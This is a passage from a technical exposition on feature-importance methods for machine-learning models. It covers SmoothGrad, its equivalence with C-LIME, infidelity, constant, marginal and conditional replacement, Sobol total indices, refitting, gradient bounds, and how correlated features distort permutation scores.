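The right-hand side uses only the model's outputs, so it works even for a decision tree. If f has no jumps, the slope of g also equals the average slope of f at the noisy inputs, by a form of Stein's lemma. For the four models in the table, with σ = 0.5, the smoothed slopes at zero are 2, 0, 1 and 0.67. Smoothing removes the ripples from the third model and reveals the split in the fourth. The smoothed slope is still zero for x² because the output rises equally on both sides, so a feature can have a smoothed slope of zero and a positive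 noise score.

In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) used this kind of averaging to clean up sensitivity maps, which show the gradient of a class's score with respect to each pixel. These maps are often speckled with apparently random pixels. The researchers suspected that the gradient fluctuates sharply between nearly identical images. To check, they moved gradually from a photograph to a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and tracked the gradient at one pixel. It changed substantially, even though the network classified every image along the way correctly.

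SmoothGrad makes many copies of an image, adds independent normal noise to all the pixels of each copy at once, and averages the resulting gradients. By the identity above, this average estimates the exact gradient of the noise-averaged network. Smilkov and colleagues found that a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the pixel range worked well, though the best level depended on the image. They also found that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps cleaner, and combining this with SmoothGrad worked best.

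Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps by eye, since nobody knows which pixels the maps should highlight. They acknowledge that the speckles might mark scattered pixels that are central to the network's decision. A smoothed map describes how the network responds on average to noisy copies of the image, so it doesn't settle whether they do. A person may still find that average easier to understand than the network's response to the original image.

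The neighbourhood may also contain images with impossible pixel values. A white pixel is at the top of its range, so half of all noise values push it out. If brightness values are spread evenly over the range, noise with a standard deviation of 15% of the range puts about 12% of them outside it. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to these out-of-range samples, puts their share at up to 12.62%, and proposes adapting the sampling to avoid them. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), which develops a theory of why adding noise smooths gradients, discusses the variants NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of its inputs, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both. Researchers also add noise to a network's hidden activations, as the section on images and language models describes.

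### The equivalence with LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, runs the model on altered copies of one input and fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the outputs. Copies closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and a penalty discourages the simple model from using many features. LIME uses the simple model's coefficients as the explanation.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, studied C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features. It draws the copies from a normal distribution centred on the input and fits an ordinary linear regression, without LIME's weights or penalty. They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same answer in expectation if both use the same noise. With one feature, this follows from the identity above. The slope of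 the regression line is the covariance of the noise and the output divided by the variance of the noise, which is the right-hand side. SmoothGrad averages the model's slopes, which gives the left-hand side. The proof for many features works the same way, even if the noise is correlated between them. In the three-feature example, both methods return 2, 1 and 0 at every input.

The equivalence doesn't extend to LIME's default implementation, which also sorts continuous features into bins, and it doesn't determine how many samples each method needs. For a linear model, SmoothGrad is exact after one sample, while a regression needs at least one sample per unknown coefficient. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 inputs, so fitting C-LIME to individual pixels would be impractical. The difference matters less with few features. Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks that predict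 bankruptcies and online purchases from 15 or fewer features, and found that the two explanations nearly matched after about 100 samples.

They also proved that noise limits how quickly the explanation can change between neighbouring inputs. If the size of the gradient never exceeds M, moving the input by a distance r changes the explanation by at most Mr/(2σ), so doubling the noise halves the bound. In their experiments, however, explanations with less noise became stable after fewer samples. The theorem applies to the expected explanation, but the experiments averaged a limited number of samples, and such an average varies more when the noise is large.

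### Infidelity

Noise can also test scores that came from another method. An attribution assigns a number to each feature for one prediction, and if the numbers are slopes, they predict how the output will change when the features move. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the infidelity of an attribution as the mean squared gap between the change it predicts and the change that occurs:

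infidelity = E[ ( I·Φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ].

Here Φ is the set of attribution scores, one per feature, and I is a random disturbance that the analyst subtracts from the input. The product I·Φ multiplies each feature's disturbance by its score and adds up the results.

In the three-feature example, the attribution (2, 1, 0) has an infidelity of zero for any disturbance. The attribution (1, 1, 1) wrongly moves half of the credit for water temperature to air temperature, so its gap is I3 − I1. If the disturbances are independent with σ = 0.5, its infidelity is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If they have a correlation of 0.8, like the features themselves, it falls to 0.1. If the analyst always moves both temperatures by the same amount, the infidelity is zero, the same as for the correct attribution.

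Minimising infidelity is a least-squares problem, and its solution is

Φ* = ( E[ I Iᵀ ] )⁻¹ E[ I × ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ],

where I Iᵀ is the matrix of products between the disturbances of each pair of features. The inverse exists only if no combination of features always stays fixed, which rules out moving the two temperatures together. Yeh and colleagues write the solution in terms of integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes along a straight line between two inputs. They show that several well-known attributions minimise infidelity for particular disturbances, and the Gaussian identity adds SmoothGrad to the list.

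| Disturbance | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | Gradient |
| Independent normal noise on all features | SmoothGrad |
| Setting one feature at a time to zero | Occlusion, after multiplying each score by the feature's value |
| Setting random subsets to zero, with particular probabilities for each subset size | Shapley value, after the same multiplication |
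| Moving all features to one fixed baseline | Any attribution whose scores, times the changes in the features, add up to the change in output |

This makes infidelity a poor neutral measure for comparing methods, because the choice of disturbance largely determines which method scores best. That dependence also helps explain why methods disagree so often. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They treat the distribution of disturbances as one of five choices that define an attribution, and ask researchers to report it.

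Infidelity is more useful once the analyst has chosen a disturbance. For the rippled model in the earlier table, with σ = 0.5, the plain slope of 6 has an infidelity of 6.26 and the smoothed slope of 1 has one of 0.005. Yeh and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect in real networks. On images of handwritten digits, smoothing the gradient lowered its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84, and an attribution they had optimised for the disturbance used in the test reached 0.51. On ordinary photographs, where they used a different disturbance and multiplied the scores by the pixel values, smoothing made almost no difference (0.25 against 0.24).

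Yeh and colleagues also asked 16 people to work out from explanations whether a network was relying on a picture of an animal or on the caption beside it. People were right 47% of the time with plain gradients, 50% with SmoothGrad and 53% with integrated gradients, all close to guessing. With the attribution that minimised infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. But the disturbance used for that attribution removed either the left or the right half of the image, which matched the split between picture and caption. The experiment is therefore better evidence that matching the disturbance to the question helps than that low infidelity helps in general.

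## Replacing a feature with other values from the data

Additive noise leaves part of a feature's original value in place. To measure the effect of removing the feature from a model, the analyst has to replace the value entirely. The new value can be a constant, a draw from the feature's marginal distribution, or a draw from its conditional distribution given the other features. In the three-feature example, these choices give mean squared prediction changes of 4, 8 and 2.88, respectively, for the water temperature X1, and 1, 2 and 2 for the nutrient level X2. The ratio between the two features' scores therefore also depends on the choice of replacement.

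### The three replacement schemes

Constant replacement is the cheapest. The analyst sets the feature to the same number in every row, usually zero or the mean, and runs the model once on the altered data. For marginal replacement, the analyst shuffles the column or fills it with random draws from itself. Conditional replacement takes more work:

1. Take a row and note the values of all the other features.
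2. Find how the feature is distributed among cases with those values.
3. Draw a new value from that distribution without looking at the target.
4. Run the model on the altered row, record the change, and go on to the next row.

Step 2 is the hard one on real data, and the section on correlated features covers ways to do it. In the three-feature example, step 2 can be done exactly because, given the air temperature X3, the water temperature is normal with mean 0.8 × X3 and standard deviation 0.6.

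The three schemes differ in what they preserve:

| Replacement | Keeps the feature's own distribution? | Keeps its relation to the other features? | Keeps its relation to the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | No | No | No |
| Marginal | Yes | No | No |
| Conditional | Yes | Yes | Only the part that runs through the other features |

On a day with X1 = 1.5, X2 = 0.5 and X3 = 1, the model predicts 3.5. Setting X1 to its mean of zero lowers the prediction to 0.5. Marginal replacement also gives predictions with mean 0.5, but their standard deviation is 2. Conditional replacement gives predictions with mean 2.1 and standard deviation 1.2, because warm air still implies fairly warm water.

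When an analyst replaces a feature with a constant, the score depends on which constant the analyst picks. In a linear model, if the feature has coefficient b and variance V, and the constant is at distance d from the feature's mean, the mean squared prediction change is b²(V + d²). For nutrients, the score is 1 if the constant is the mean. But if the laboratory reports nutrients on a scale where zero is two standard deviations below the mean, and the analyst uses zero, the score is 5. This is higher than the score of 4 for water temperature set to its mean. Random replacement avoids this choice because the new values have the same mean and spread as the old ones.

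### Why half the squared change is a variance

Suppose A and B are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean μ and variance V. Then

E[(A − B)²] = E[A²] + E[B²] − 2 E[A] E[B] = 2(E[A²] − μ²) = 2V.

E[AB] equals E[A] E[B] because A and B are independent. For two fair dice, the squared difference between the numbers averages about 5.83, twice the variance of one die (about 2.92).

Now write X₋ⱼ for all the features except feature j, and hold them at their values in one row. Under conditional replacement, the original value of feature j and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution. The outputs f and f′ are therefore independent draws from a common distribution too, and their mean squared difference is twice its variance. Averaging over the rows gives

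½ E[(f − f′)²] = E[Var(f | X₋ⱼ)].

The right-hand side is the total index, or total Sobol index, which is the expected variance that remains in the model's output when we know every feature except j. (Many programs divide it by the output's total variance to get a proportion.) Water temperature has a remaining variance of 0.36 once we know the air temperature, and the model doubles water temperature, so its total index is 4 × 0.36 = 1.44. The total index is 1 for nutrients and 0 for air temperature.

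This proof holds for any model with finite output variance, as long as the replacement values come from the true conditional distribution. It doesn't require that the features be independent or that the model predict well.

Gao and Zhao (2024), in *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, point out that the same half-difference appears in the study of heredity. Imagine giving everyone a twin who grows up in exactly the same environment but has an independent draw of genes. Half the mean squared difference in height between twins, divided by the variance of height, is the share of the variation that involves genes. Here the genes are the replaced feature and the environment is X₋ⱼ. (The argument needs genes and environment to be independent, which is a much-disputed assumption for real families.)

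### Refitting and other routes to the same number

Refitting the model without a feature seems to have little to do with replacing the feature's values, since it involves two models instead of one. This method is usually called LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", where a covariate is a feature. The score is the new model's average loss minus the original model's, on the same held-out rows.

Yet LOCO and conditional replacement estimate the same quantity if each model is the best possible predictor from its features. For squared error, this means f(X) is the true average of Y among cases with features X. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) collects the equalities that follow from this condition. The symbol f₋ⱼ denotes the best predictor without feature j. In the three-feature example, the best predictor without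 water temperature is 1.6 × X3 + X2.

The function f₋ⱼ is the average of f over feature j with the other features fixed, because averaging Y over all cases with the same X₋ⱼ is the same as averaging Y within each value of feature j and then averaging the results. The mean squared difference between f and f₋ⱼ is therefore the average variance left in f when the other features are fixed, which is the total index.

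For LOCO, split the error of the smaller model into two parts:

Y − f₋ⱼ = (Y − f) + (f − f₋ⱼ).

Squaring this gives the original squared error, the squared gap between the models, and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because a best predictor's error Y − f averages to zero whatever values the features take. So refitting raises the mean squared error by exactly the total index.

The same split works for conditional replacement, with f′ in place of f₋ⱼ. The cross term is again zero because the new value is drawn without using Y. The error increase therefore equals the mean squared prediction change, which is twice the total index. Half of this increase equals the error increase from refitting.

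Analysts often report model quality as R², the share of the target's variance that the model explains. The loss in R² from refitting, multiplied by the variance of the target, is the total index once more. With e of variance 1, the target in the three-feature example has variance 6, and the numbers are:

| Quantity | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance left in the prediction | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |
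| Mean squared error after refitting without the feature | 2.44 | 2 | 1 |
| Rise from the original error of 1 | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |
| Half the error increase under conditional replacement | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |
| R² without the feature (0.833 with all three) | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.833 |
| Loss in R² × 6 | 1.44 | 1 | 0 |

The first formula in the published list needs correcting. It gives the variance left in the target Y, which also includes the variance of e. The scores would then be 2.44, 2 and 1, so even the useless air temperature would score 1. The formula must use the variance of the prediction, as in the definition in *MDA for random forests* (Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet, 2021).

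Bénard and colleagues also showed how to compute the total index from a random forest without retraining or sampling. When a case reaches a split on feature j, their algorithm sends it down both branches. It then predicts the average target of the training cases that land in the same set of leaves, so the prediction doesn't depend on feature j. The algorithm's computing time doesn't depend on the number of features, whereas the time for refitting grows with the square of that number.

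### A correction for the number of draws

The factor of two comes from using a single replacement value per row. Suppose instead that the analyst draws K values, averages the K predictions, and then computes the error of that average. The average misses f₋ⱼ by a sampling error whose variance is 1/K times the variance of a single prediction. The error increase then estimates

(1 + 1/K) × total index.

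For water temperature this is 2.88 with one draw, 2.16 with two and 1.58 with ten. Multiplying by K/(K + 1) brings all of them back to 1.44. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion derived this correction in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025). They note that Giles Hooker and colleagues, in a theorem published in 2021, equated conditional replacement with refitting and missed the factor of two.

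The correction doesn't apply if the analyst averages the losses instead of the predictions, as in Merrick's formula. The result is then 2.88 for any number of draws, and the right correction is always to halve it. These differences don't change a ranking as long as every feature gets the same treatment, but they matter when someone compares a conditional score from one program with a refitting score from another and concludes that they disagree.

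### Log loss and information

For classifiers with log loss (cross-entropy), refitting estimates the conditional mutual information between the feature and the target. This is how much learning the feature reduces uncertainty about the class, on average, when we already know the other features. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit.

In the earlier example, a disease has two symptoms, each found in 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. The best predictor that sees one symptom has an average log loss of 0.72 bits, and the best predictor that sees both has a loss of 0.54 bits. The other symptom's importance score is the difference, 0.18 bits.

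Averaging the predictions over many conditional draws and then taking the log loss also gives 0.18. Single draws raise the loss by 0.38 bits, and halving that gives 0.19 instead. The proof that the two methods agree relied on squares, so it doesn't apply to log loss. The gap is small here, but it isn't guaranteed to be in general.

### When the model is not the best predictor

The equalities fail for real models, which are never quite the best possible predictors. The two faulty models of Y = X1 + e from the discussion of error increase show by how much. The model 0.5X1 underweights a useful feature, and the model X1 + 0.5X4 uses pure noise. The refitted model here is the best possible one without the feature.

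| Score | X1 in the model 0.5X1 | X4 in the model X1 + 0.5X4 |
|---|---|---|
| Total index of the best predictor | 1 | 0 |
| Error increase from refitting | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Half the error increase from replacement | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half the mean squared prediction change | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For X1, the four supposedly equal quantities all differ. Refitting gives X4 a negative score because the new model is better than the old one. The last row is still the total index of the output of the model being examined.

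Researchers disagree about whether scores from conditional replacement and refitting are comparable. Christoph Molnar argues that they aren't, because conditional replacement describes one model, while refitting describes the learning algorithm and how it adapts to the loss of a feature. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that the model is only a stand-in for the process that generated the data, so methods that estimate the same property of that process should be grouped together. Their reply is convincing for claims about the data, provided the models are accurate. It doesn't help someone auditing a particular model, because a new model trained without the feature gives evidence about something other than the model being audited.

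Even for claims about the data, errors affect the methods differently. Under conditional replacement, a feature that adds nothing to the others scores zero if the model ignores it, however bad the replacement values are. It also scores zero on average if the replacement values are right, however much the model has overfitted to it, as with X4. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call this double robustness. Refitting lacks this protection because it subtracts the errors of two separately trained models, and those errors need not cancel. For linear models with normally distributed features, the same researchers prove that the average error in a useless feature's score shrinks in proportion to 1/n for refitting and 1/n² for conditional replacement, where n is the number of training examples.

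Simulations by Reyero Lobo and colleagues fit the theory. In one with 50 correlated features and a target full of interactions, refitting and conditional replacement converged on the same total index for an important feature, but refitting gave more variable scores for useless features. On a bike-sharing dataset, all the methods that target the total index again gave similar values and rankings, with more scatter from refitting. Agreement on one real dataset is modest evidence, because its true total indices are unknown. The advantage of conditional replacement also depends on the features being easier to predict from one another than the target is. That is plausible for readings from a single instrument, for example, but may not hold elsewhere.

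### What shuffling estimates

For a linear model, the shuffling score is twice the squared coefficient times the feature's variance. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, state this for a least-squares model scored on its own training data, where the result is exact if we average over all possible shuffles. Their formula has the sum of squared deviations in place of the variance because they add up the changes in loss instead of averaging them. The reason for the result is the same as before, except that the two independent draws now come from the marginal distribution.

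In the three-feature example, this gives scores of 8, 2 and 0. The formula doesn't include the correlation of 0.8 between water and air temperature, so the scores would be the same if the two were uncorrelated. The formula for conditional replacement is the same, except that it replaces the full variance with the variance that remains after we know the other features. It gives 2.88, 2 and 0. The conditional score for water temperature falls as the correlation rises, and it drops below the score for nutrients when the correlation is above about 0.87.

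For models in general, Bénard and colleagues split the shuffling score of a best predictor into three parts, none of which can be negative:

- **The total index.** For water temperature this is 1.44.
- **The total index computed on shuffled data.** This is the variance left in the output when the feature varies over its whole marginal distribution and the others stay fixed. For water temperature it is 4.
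- **A dependence term.** This is the mean squared shift in the average prediction when the conditional distribution gives way to the marginal one. On a day with air temperature X3, the average contribution of water temperature changes from 1.6 × X3 to zero, and the mean square of that shift is 2.56.

The three terms add up to 8. When features are independent, the dependence term is zero and the other two are equal, so the shuffling score is exactly twice the total index. Nutrients are independent of both temperatures, so their score is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

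Bénard and colleagues derived this split to find out what random forest software computes, and found that popular packages compute different things. Some measure the error of each tree after shuffling, and others measure the error of the whole forest on a shuffled test set. Both versions converge on the full sum. The Ishwaran-Kogalur version shuffles separately for each tree and averages the trees' predictions before computing the error. This averages out the second part, leaving 1.44 + 2.56 = 4 for water temperature. A user who switches packages could therefore see the score halve with the same data and forest.

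A score of zero is easier to interpret than a nonzero one. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose that, at minimum, a score should be zero exactly when the feature adds no information about the target beyond what the other features contain. They prove that constant, marginal and conditional replacement all meet this requirement when the model is a best predictor and the noise in the target is independent of the features. This result contradicts a common view that shuffling only detects whether a feature is related to the target on its own.

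Shuffling a feature can raise a model's error rate even when that feature alone is useless for predicting the target. Suppose feature A is a fair coin toss, the target is a second, independent toss, and feature B records whether the two differ. A alone doesn't help predict the target, but A and B together determine it, so shuffling A raises the error rate of a model that uses both features from 0 to 50%.

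But the condition on the noise matters. If a feature affects only how widely the target varies and not its average, the best prediction under squared error doesn't depend on the feature, and all of these scores are zero. For example, a feature that indicates how uncertain tomorrow's temperature is, but not whether it will be warm, would score zero.

### Main effects and interactions

A total index covers everything a feature does, including what it does only in combination with others. When the features are independent, functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) separates these effects. It writes any function with finite variance as a sum:

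f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + …

The constant f₀ is the average output. The main effect fᵢ is the average output at a given value of Xᵢ, minus f₀. The interaction fᵢⱼ is the average output at given values of Xᵢ and Xⱼ, minus f₀ and both main effects. Terms for larger groups follow the same pattern. Each term averages to zero over any one of its features. This makes the terms uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

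The total index of a feature j is then the sum of the variances of all the terms that contain it. This is because holding every other feature fixed turns the terms without j into constants, which contribute no variance, while the terms with j keep their variance on average. The first-order index is the variance of the main effect, and a large gap between the two indices means that the feature acts mostly through interactions.

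In f = X1 + X2, where the features are independent and each has variance 1, the features do not interact. Each feature's first-order and total indices are both 1, and the total indices add up to the output variance of 2.

The product f = X1X2 behaves very differently. If X1 is known and X2 is not, the average output is zero whatever X1 is, so both main effects vanish. All the variance, which is 1, belongs to the interaction. Both total indices include it, so each of them is 1 and they sum to 2, twice the variance there is to explain. Shuffling either feature gives a score of 2. Nobody should read such scores as shares of a whole, then, because an interaction counts in full for every feature that takes part in it. (Shapley values divide it among them instead.)

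*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) applies the gap between the two indices to photographs. The method fades regions of an image towards a plain colour by random amounts. The decomposition applies to these amounts because they are independent by design, even though the pixels in a photograph are far from independent. In a picture of a lynx, one region affected the network's output only if an eye was also visible.

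The method doesn't require a trained model. In *Pinpointing Pivot Points*, Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues (2026) apply it to the choices researchers make when analysing data, such as whether to drop incomplete records. They run the analysis under every combination of choices, measure how much the result varies when only one choice changes, and average over the other choices. Measuring the variation by its variance gives Sobol indices. Replacing the variance with the range and the average with the maximum identifies choices that are usually harmless but occasionally reverse a conclusion.

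*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) warns that the decomposition extends badly to correlated features, and that some attempts to extend it produce negative "variances". The total index still applies, because its definition as leftover variance makes sense for any joint distribution, and *Factor Importance Ranking and Selection using Total Indices* (2024) uses it in that general form. But it no longer corresponds to a sum of terms. In the three-feature example, the model's output has variance 5, while the total indices add up to only 2.44. Most of the missing variance is information that water and air temperature share, which neither index counts because the other feature could supply it.

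### A bound from gradients

Estimating total indices can take many runs of the model, which is a problem when one run of a flood simulation takes hours. If the program also returns its gradient, there is a cheaper way to rule features out. For independent features,

total index ≤ C × mean squared slope,

where C depends only on the feature's distribution.

The bound follows from a Poincaré inequality, which limits the variance of a function of one variable to at most a constant C times its mean squared slope. With all the other features fixed, f depends on feature j alone, so the inequality applies. Averaging both sides over the other features gives the total index on the left and C times the overall mean squared slope on the right.

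For a normally distributed feature, C is the variance. In *Poincaré inequalities on intervals* (2016), Roustant, Barthe and Iooss worked out C for other distributions that engineers use, such as truncated normal and triangular ones. They suggest dropping a feature if the bound is below, say, 5% of the output variance.

For linear models with independent normal features the bound is exact. If the temperatures in the three-feature example were uncorrelated, the squared slopes 4, 1 and 0 would equal the total indices. In other cases it can be very loose:

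| Model, with one standard normal feature | Mean squared slope | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 4 | 4 |
| x² | 4 | 2 |
| x + 0.1 sin(50x) | 13.5 | 1.005 |
| 0 if x < 0.3, otherwise 1 | 0 (except at the jump) | 0.24 |

The tiny ripples in the third model raise the mean squared slope more than thirteenfold but barely change the total index. A small bound is therefore good evidence that a feature doesn't matter, but a large bound is only weak evidence that it does. The last model violates the inequality because it has a jump, so the bound is no use for decision trees and random forests, whose predictions also jump.

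The bound also depends on how the analyst expresses the feature. Replacing each value with its percentile rank changes neither the predictions nor the total index, as long as the model converts the ranks back. But if the feature is normally distributed, the conversion is so steep in the tails that the mean squared slope is infinite. Roustant and colleagues use this example to explain why engineers can't simply convert every feature to a uniform distribution and use a single constant.

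*On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (Heredia, 2026) loosens the requirement of independence. It bounds the total index of a block of features, which may depend on each other but not on features outside the block. The inequalities give the slope more weight in some places than in others, which makes them tighter and extends them to some heavy-tailed distributions for which no finite C exists. In a flood model with correlated inputs, the weighted bounds were more accurate than earlier unweighted ones.

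## Correlated features

A feature can have a high permutation importance and still add almost nothing to what the other features reveal. Breiman ran into this with a random forest that predicted diabetes from eight variables in 768 cases. Variable 2 had by far the highest score, followed by variables 8 and 6. Breiman then trained new forests on one or two variables and measured their error on held-out cases:

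| Variables in the forest | Test error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 29.7% |
| 2 and 8 | 29.4% |
| 2 and 6 | 26.4% |
| All eight | 23.1% |

Adding variable 8 to variable 2 lowered the error by only 0.3 percentage points, while adding variable 6 lowered it by 3.3. Breiman's explanation is that variable 8 carries some of the same information as variable 2. (At one point the text names variable 6 as the one that doesn't help, but the error rates show that Breiman meant variable 8.)

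Two identical features are the extreme case of correlation. Suppose the estuary in the three-feature example has two water thermometers that always agree. A model can use twice the first reading, or it can add the two readings together. Both models make the same predictions, but the thermometers' permutation scores are 8 and 0 in the first model and 2 and 2 in the second. The data can't determine which model is right, and a new model could omit one of the thermometers and predict just as accurately.

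### How shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

Shuffling a correlated feature also creates combinations of values that the model never saw in training, so the scores depend on how the model extrapolates. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021) gives the example of a model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

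In the 2019 version of the same work, Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters. They simulated a target from ten features:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise.

Every feature was uniform between 0 and 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The features were independent, except that x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest, a small neural network and a linear model on 2,000 observations, shuffled each feature and ranked the scores. They averaged the ranks over 50 runs (10, according to their chart's caption).

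With no correlation, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly, with x1 to x5 tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They often ranked x1 and x2 above x9 too, although x9 has a larger coefficient. The linear models still ranked the features correctly.

The forests and networks had few training rows from which to learn what to predict for the shuffled data. At a correlation of 0.9, a set of 2,000 real rows will usually contain no row with x1 in its top quarter and x2 in its bottom quarter, or the reverse. After shuffling, about 250 rows have one of these combinations. The linear models extrapolated correctly because the true relationship is linear and a linear model stays linear outside its training data.

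In a second simulation, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x1 and x2 to 0.8, which ties them with x8 at an average rank of 4, counting from the least important. Larger samples eliminated the inflation in their ranks at low correlations but only reduced it at high correlations, where the ranks stayed at 5 or above even with 5,000 observations.

### Why a forest scores an irrelevant feature

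Extrapolation can make a feature seem important when it has no effect on the outcome. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 observations of y = x1 + noise, with a second feature, x2, that had a correlation of 0.9 with x1 but no effect on y. Shuffling x2 still changed the forests' predictions.

This happens because a tree can split on x2 instead of x1 and do nearly as well, since a low x2 almost always means a low x1 in real data. Such splits are common in a random forest, which considers only a random selection of features at each split. For a row with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 0.1, every tree predicts about 0.1. If shuffling changes x2 to 0.9, trees that split on x1 still predict about 0.1, but trees that split on x2 now group the row with the high cases and predict about 0.9. If 30% of the trees do this, the forest's prediction rises from 0.1 to 0.34.

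Neural networks fail differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on the same kind of data, and the networks disagreed more and more with distance from the training data. Such erratic predictions also raise the scores. (A dishonest developer can exploit the same gap by building a model that behaves differently on unnatural inputs, as a later section explains.)

Linear models can also give misleading importance scores when features are correlated. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) simulated data in which x2 was an almost exact copy of x1 and neither was related to the target. Their fitted linear model, which also allowed interactions, contained the terms 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. These terms nearly cancel on real rows. Shuffling x1 breaks the cancellation, which alone raises the mean squared error by about 0.26, from 0.01.

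How large the distortion is in practice depends on the data and the learning method. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for feature importance, happen to use a simulation very close to the three-feature example, with the same coefficients and the same correlation of 0.8. They trained a random forest on it, using 5,000 simulated rows in all:

| Score | Water temperature (X1) | Nutrients (X2) | Air temperature (X3) |
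|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, ideal model | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Shuffling, random forest | 6.67 | 1.82 | 0.152 |
| Conditional replacement, ideal model | 2.88 | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement, random forest | 3.06 | 1.87 | 0.004 |

Shuffling gave air temperature, an irrelevant feature, a score of 0.152, thousands of times the score of an irrelevant feature that was independent of the rest (0.00002). This is only about 2% of the score for water temperature, so nobody would mistake air temperature for the main driver. But a test of whether its importance is exactly zero could easily lead to the wrong conclusion that air temperature matters.

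Hooker and colleagues distinguish this extrapolation error from another effect of correlation. Shuffling ignores correlation even when the formula is known, and whether it should depends on what the analyst wants to know. Extrapolation is an estimation problem, because the score for the fitted forest differs from the score for the true relationship. For someone auditing the forest itself, the score of 0.152 correctly describes how it responds to shuffled air temperatures, but many of those responses are to weather that never occurs.

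### Drawing realistic replacements

Conditional replacement avoids most extrapolation, but on real data the analyst has to estimate the distribution to draw from. A common method uses regression:

1. Train a model to predict the feature from all the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value in each row to get a residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows.
4. Add each row's new residual to its own prediction.

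Suppose the air temperature is 2 and the water temperature is 1.9. The regression predicts 1.6 for the water, so the residual is 0.3. If we replace it with a residual of −0.5 from another day, the new water temperature is 1.1, which is cool for such a warm day but possible.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the draws approach the true conditional distribution as the training data grow, if the regression converges to the true conditional average and the residuals are independent of the other features. Normally distributed features meet the second condition, but many real features don't because their spread depends on the other features.

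*LUCID* (Wang, Katta and colleagues, 2026) shows that shuffling residuals can give wrong local scores when the spread of one feature depends on another. In one simulation, x2 is standard normal, x1 given x2 has mean zero and standard deviation |x2|, and the model is f = x1. When x2 = 0.1, realistic values of x1 lie within a few tenths of zero, but the shuffled residuals come from the whole dataset and have a standard deviation of 1. The correct local score, the mean squared prediction change for one row, is x1² + x2², but shuffled residuals give x1² + 1. Because x2² averages 1 across the dataset, the global score is still correct, so checking only that score would not reveal the error.

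Other samplers fail in other ways:

| Sampler | How it draws a value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multivariate normal | From a normal distribution fitted to all the features | Handles only numerical features and one shape of distribution |
| Shuffled residuals | Prediction plus another row's residual | Misses changes in spread |
| Trees | From rows in the same leaf of a tree that predicts the feature | Large leaves keep too much variation, and small ones hold too few rows |
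| Knockoffs | From artificial copies that can swap places with the real features without changing the joint distribution | The condition is strict, and few programs handle mixed data |
| Adversarial random forests | From a model of the joint distribution of all features | Slow, and less accurate with many features |
| Direct density estimation | From a model of the feature's full distribution given the others | Slow to fit |

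The three-feature example shows the trade-off with trees. If the tree splits the days into two groups, with above-average and below-average air temperatures, shuffling the water temperature within each group gives a score of 4.74. With four equal groups, the score is 3.59, still well above the correct 2.88. More groups would bring the score closer to the correct value, but each would have fewer days to draw from.

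Wang and colleagues estimate the conditional density directly, with a Bayesian method based on sums of trees. Their method had the best average rank for accuracy across five simulations. In the simulation with varying spread, the mean squared error of its local scores was 0.45, about the same as with adversarial random forests. The two residual methods had errors of 2.5 and 2.7, worse than ordinary shuffling at 2.1. But ordinary shuffling beat their method when the features were independent, since there was no dependence to estimate. When Wang and colleagues added up to 20 irrelevant features, the error of adversarial random forests rose sharply, while that of direct estimation was much more stable. They chose these simulations to show the weaknesses of earlier methods, so the results are better evidence that those weaknesses exist than of how the methods perform on a typical dataset.

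Shuffled residuals are probably good enough for a global score of a roughly linear model, but local scores need a sampler that reproduces the whole distribution accurately.

### Refitting and grouping

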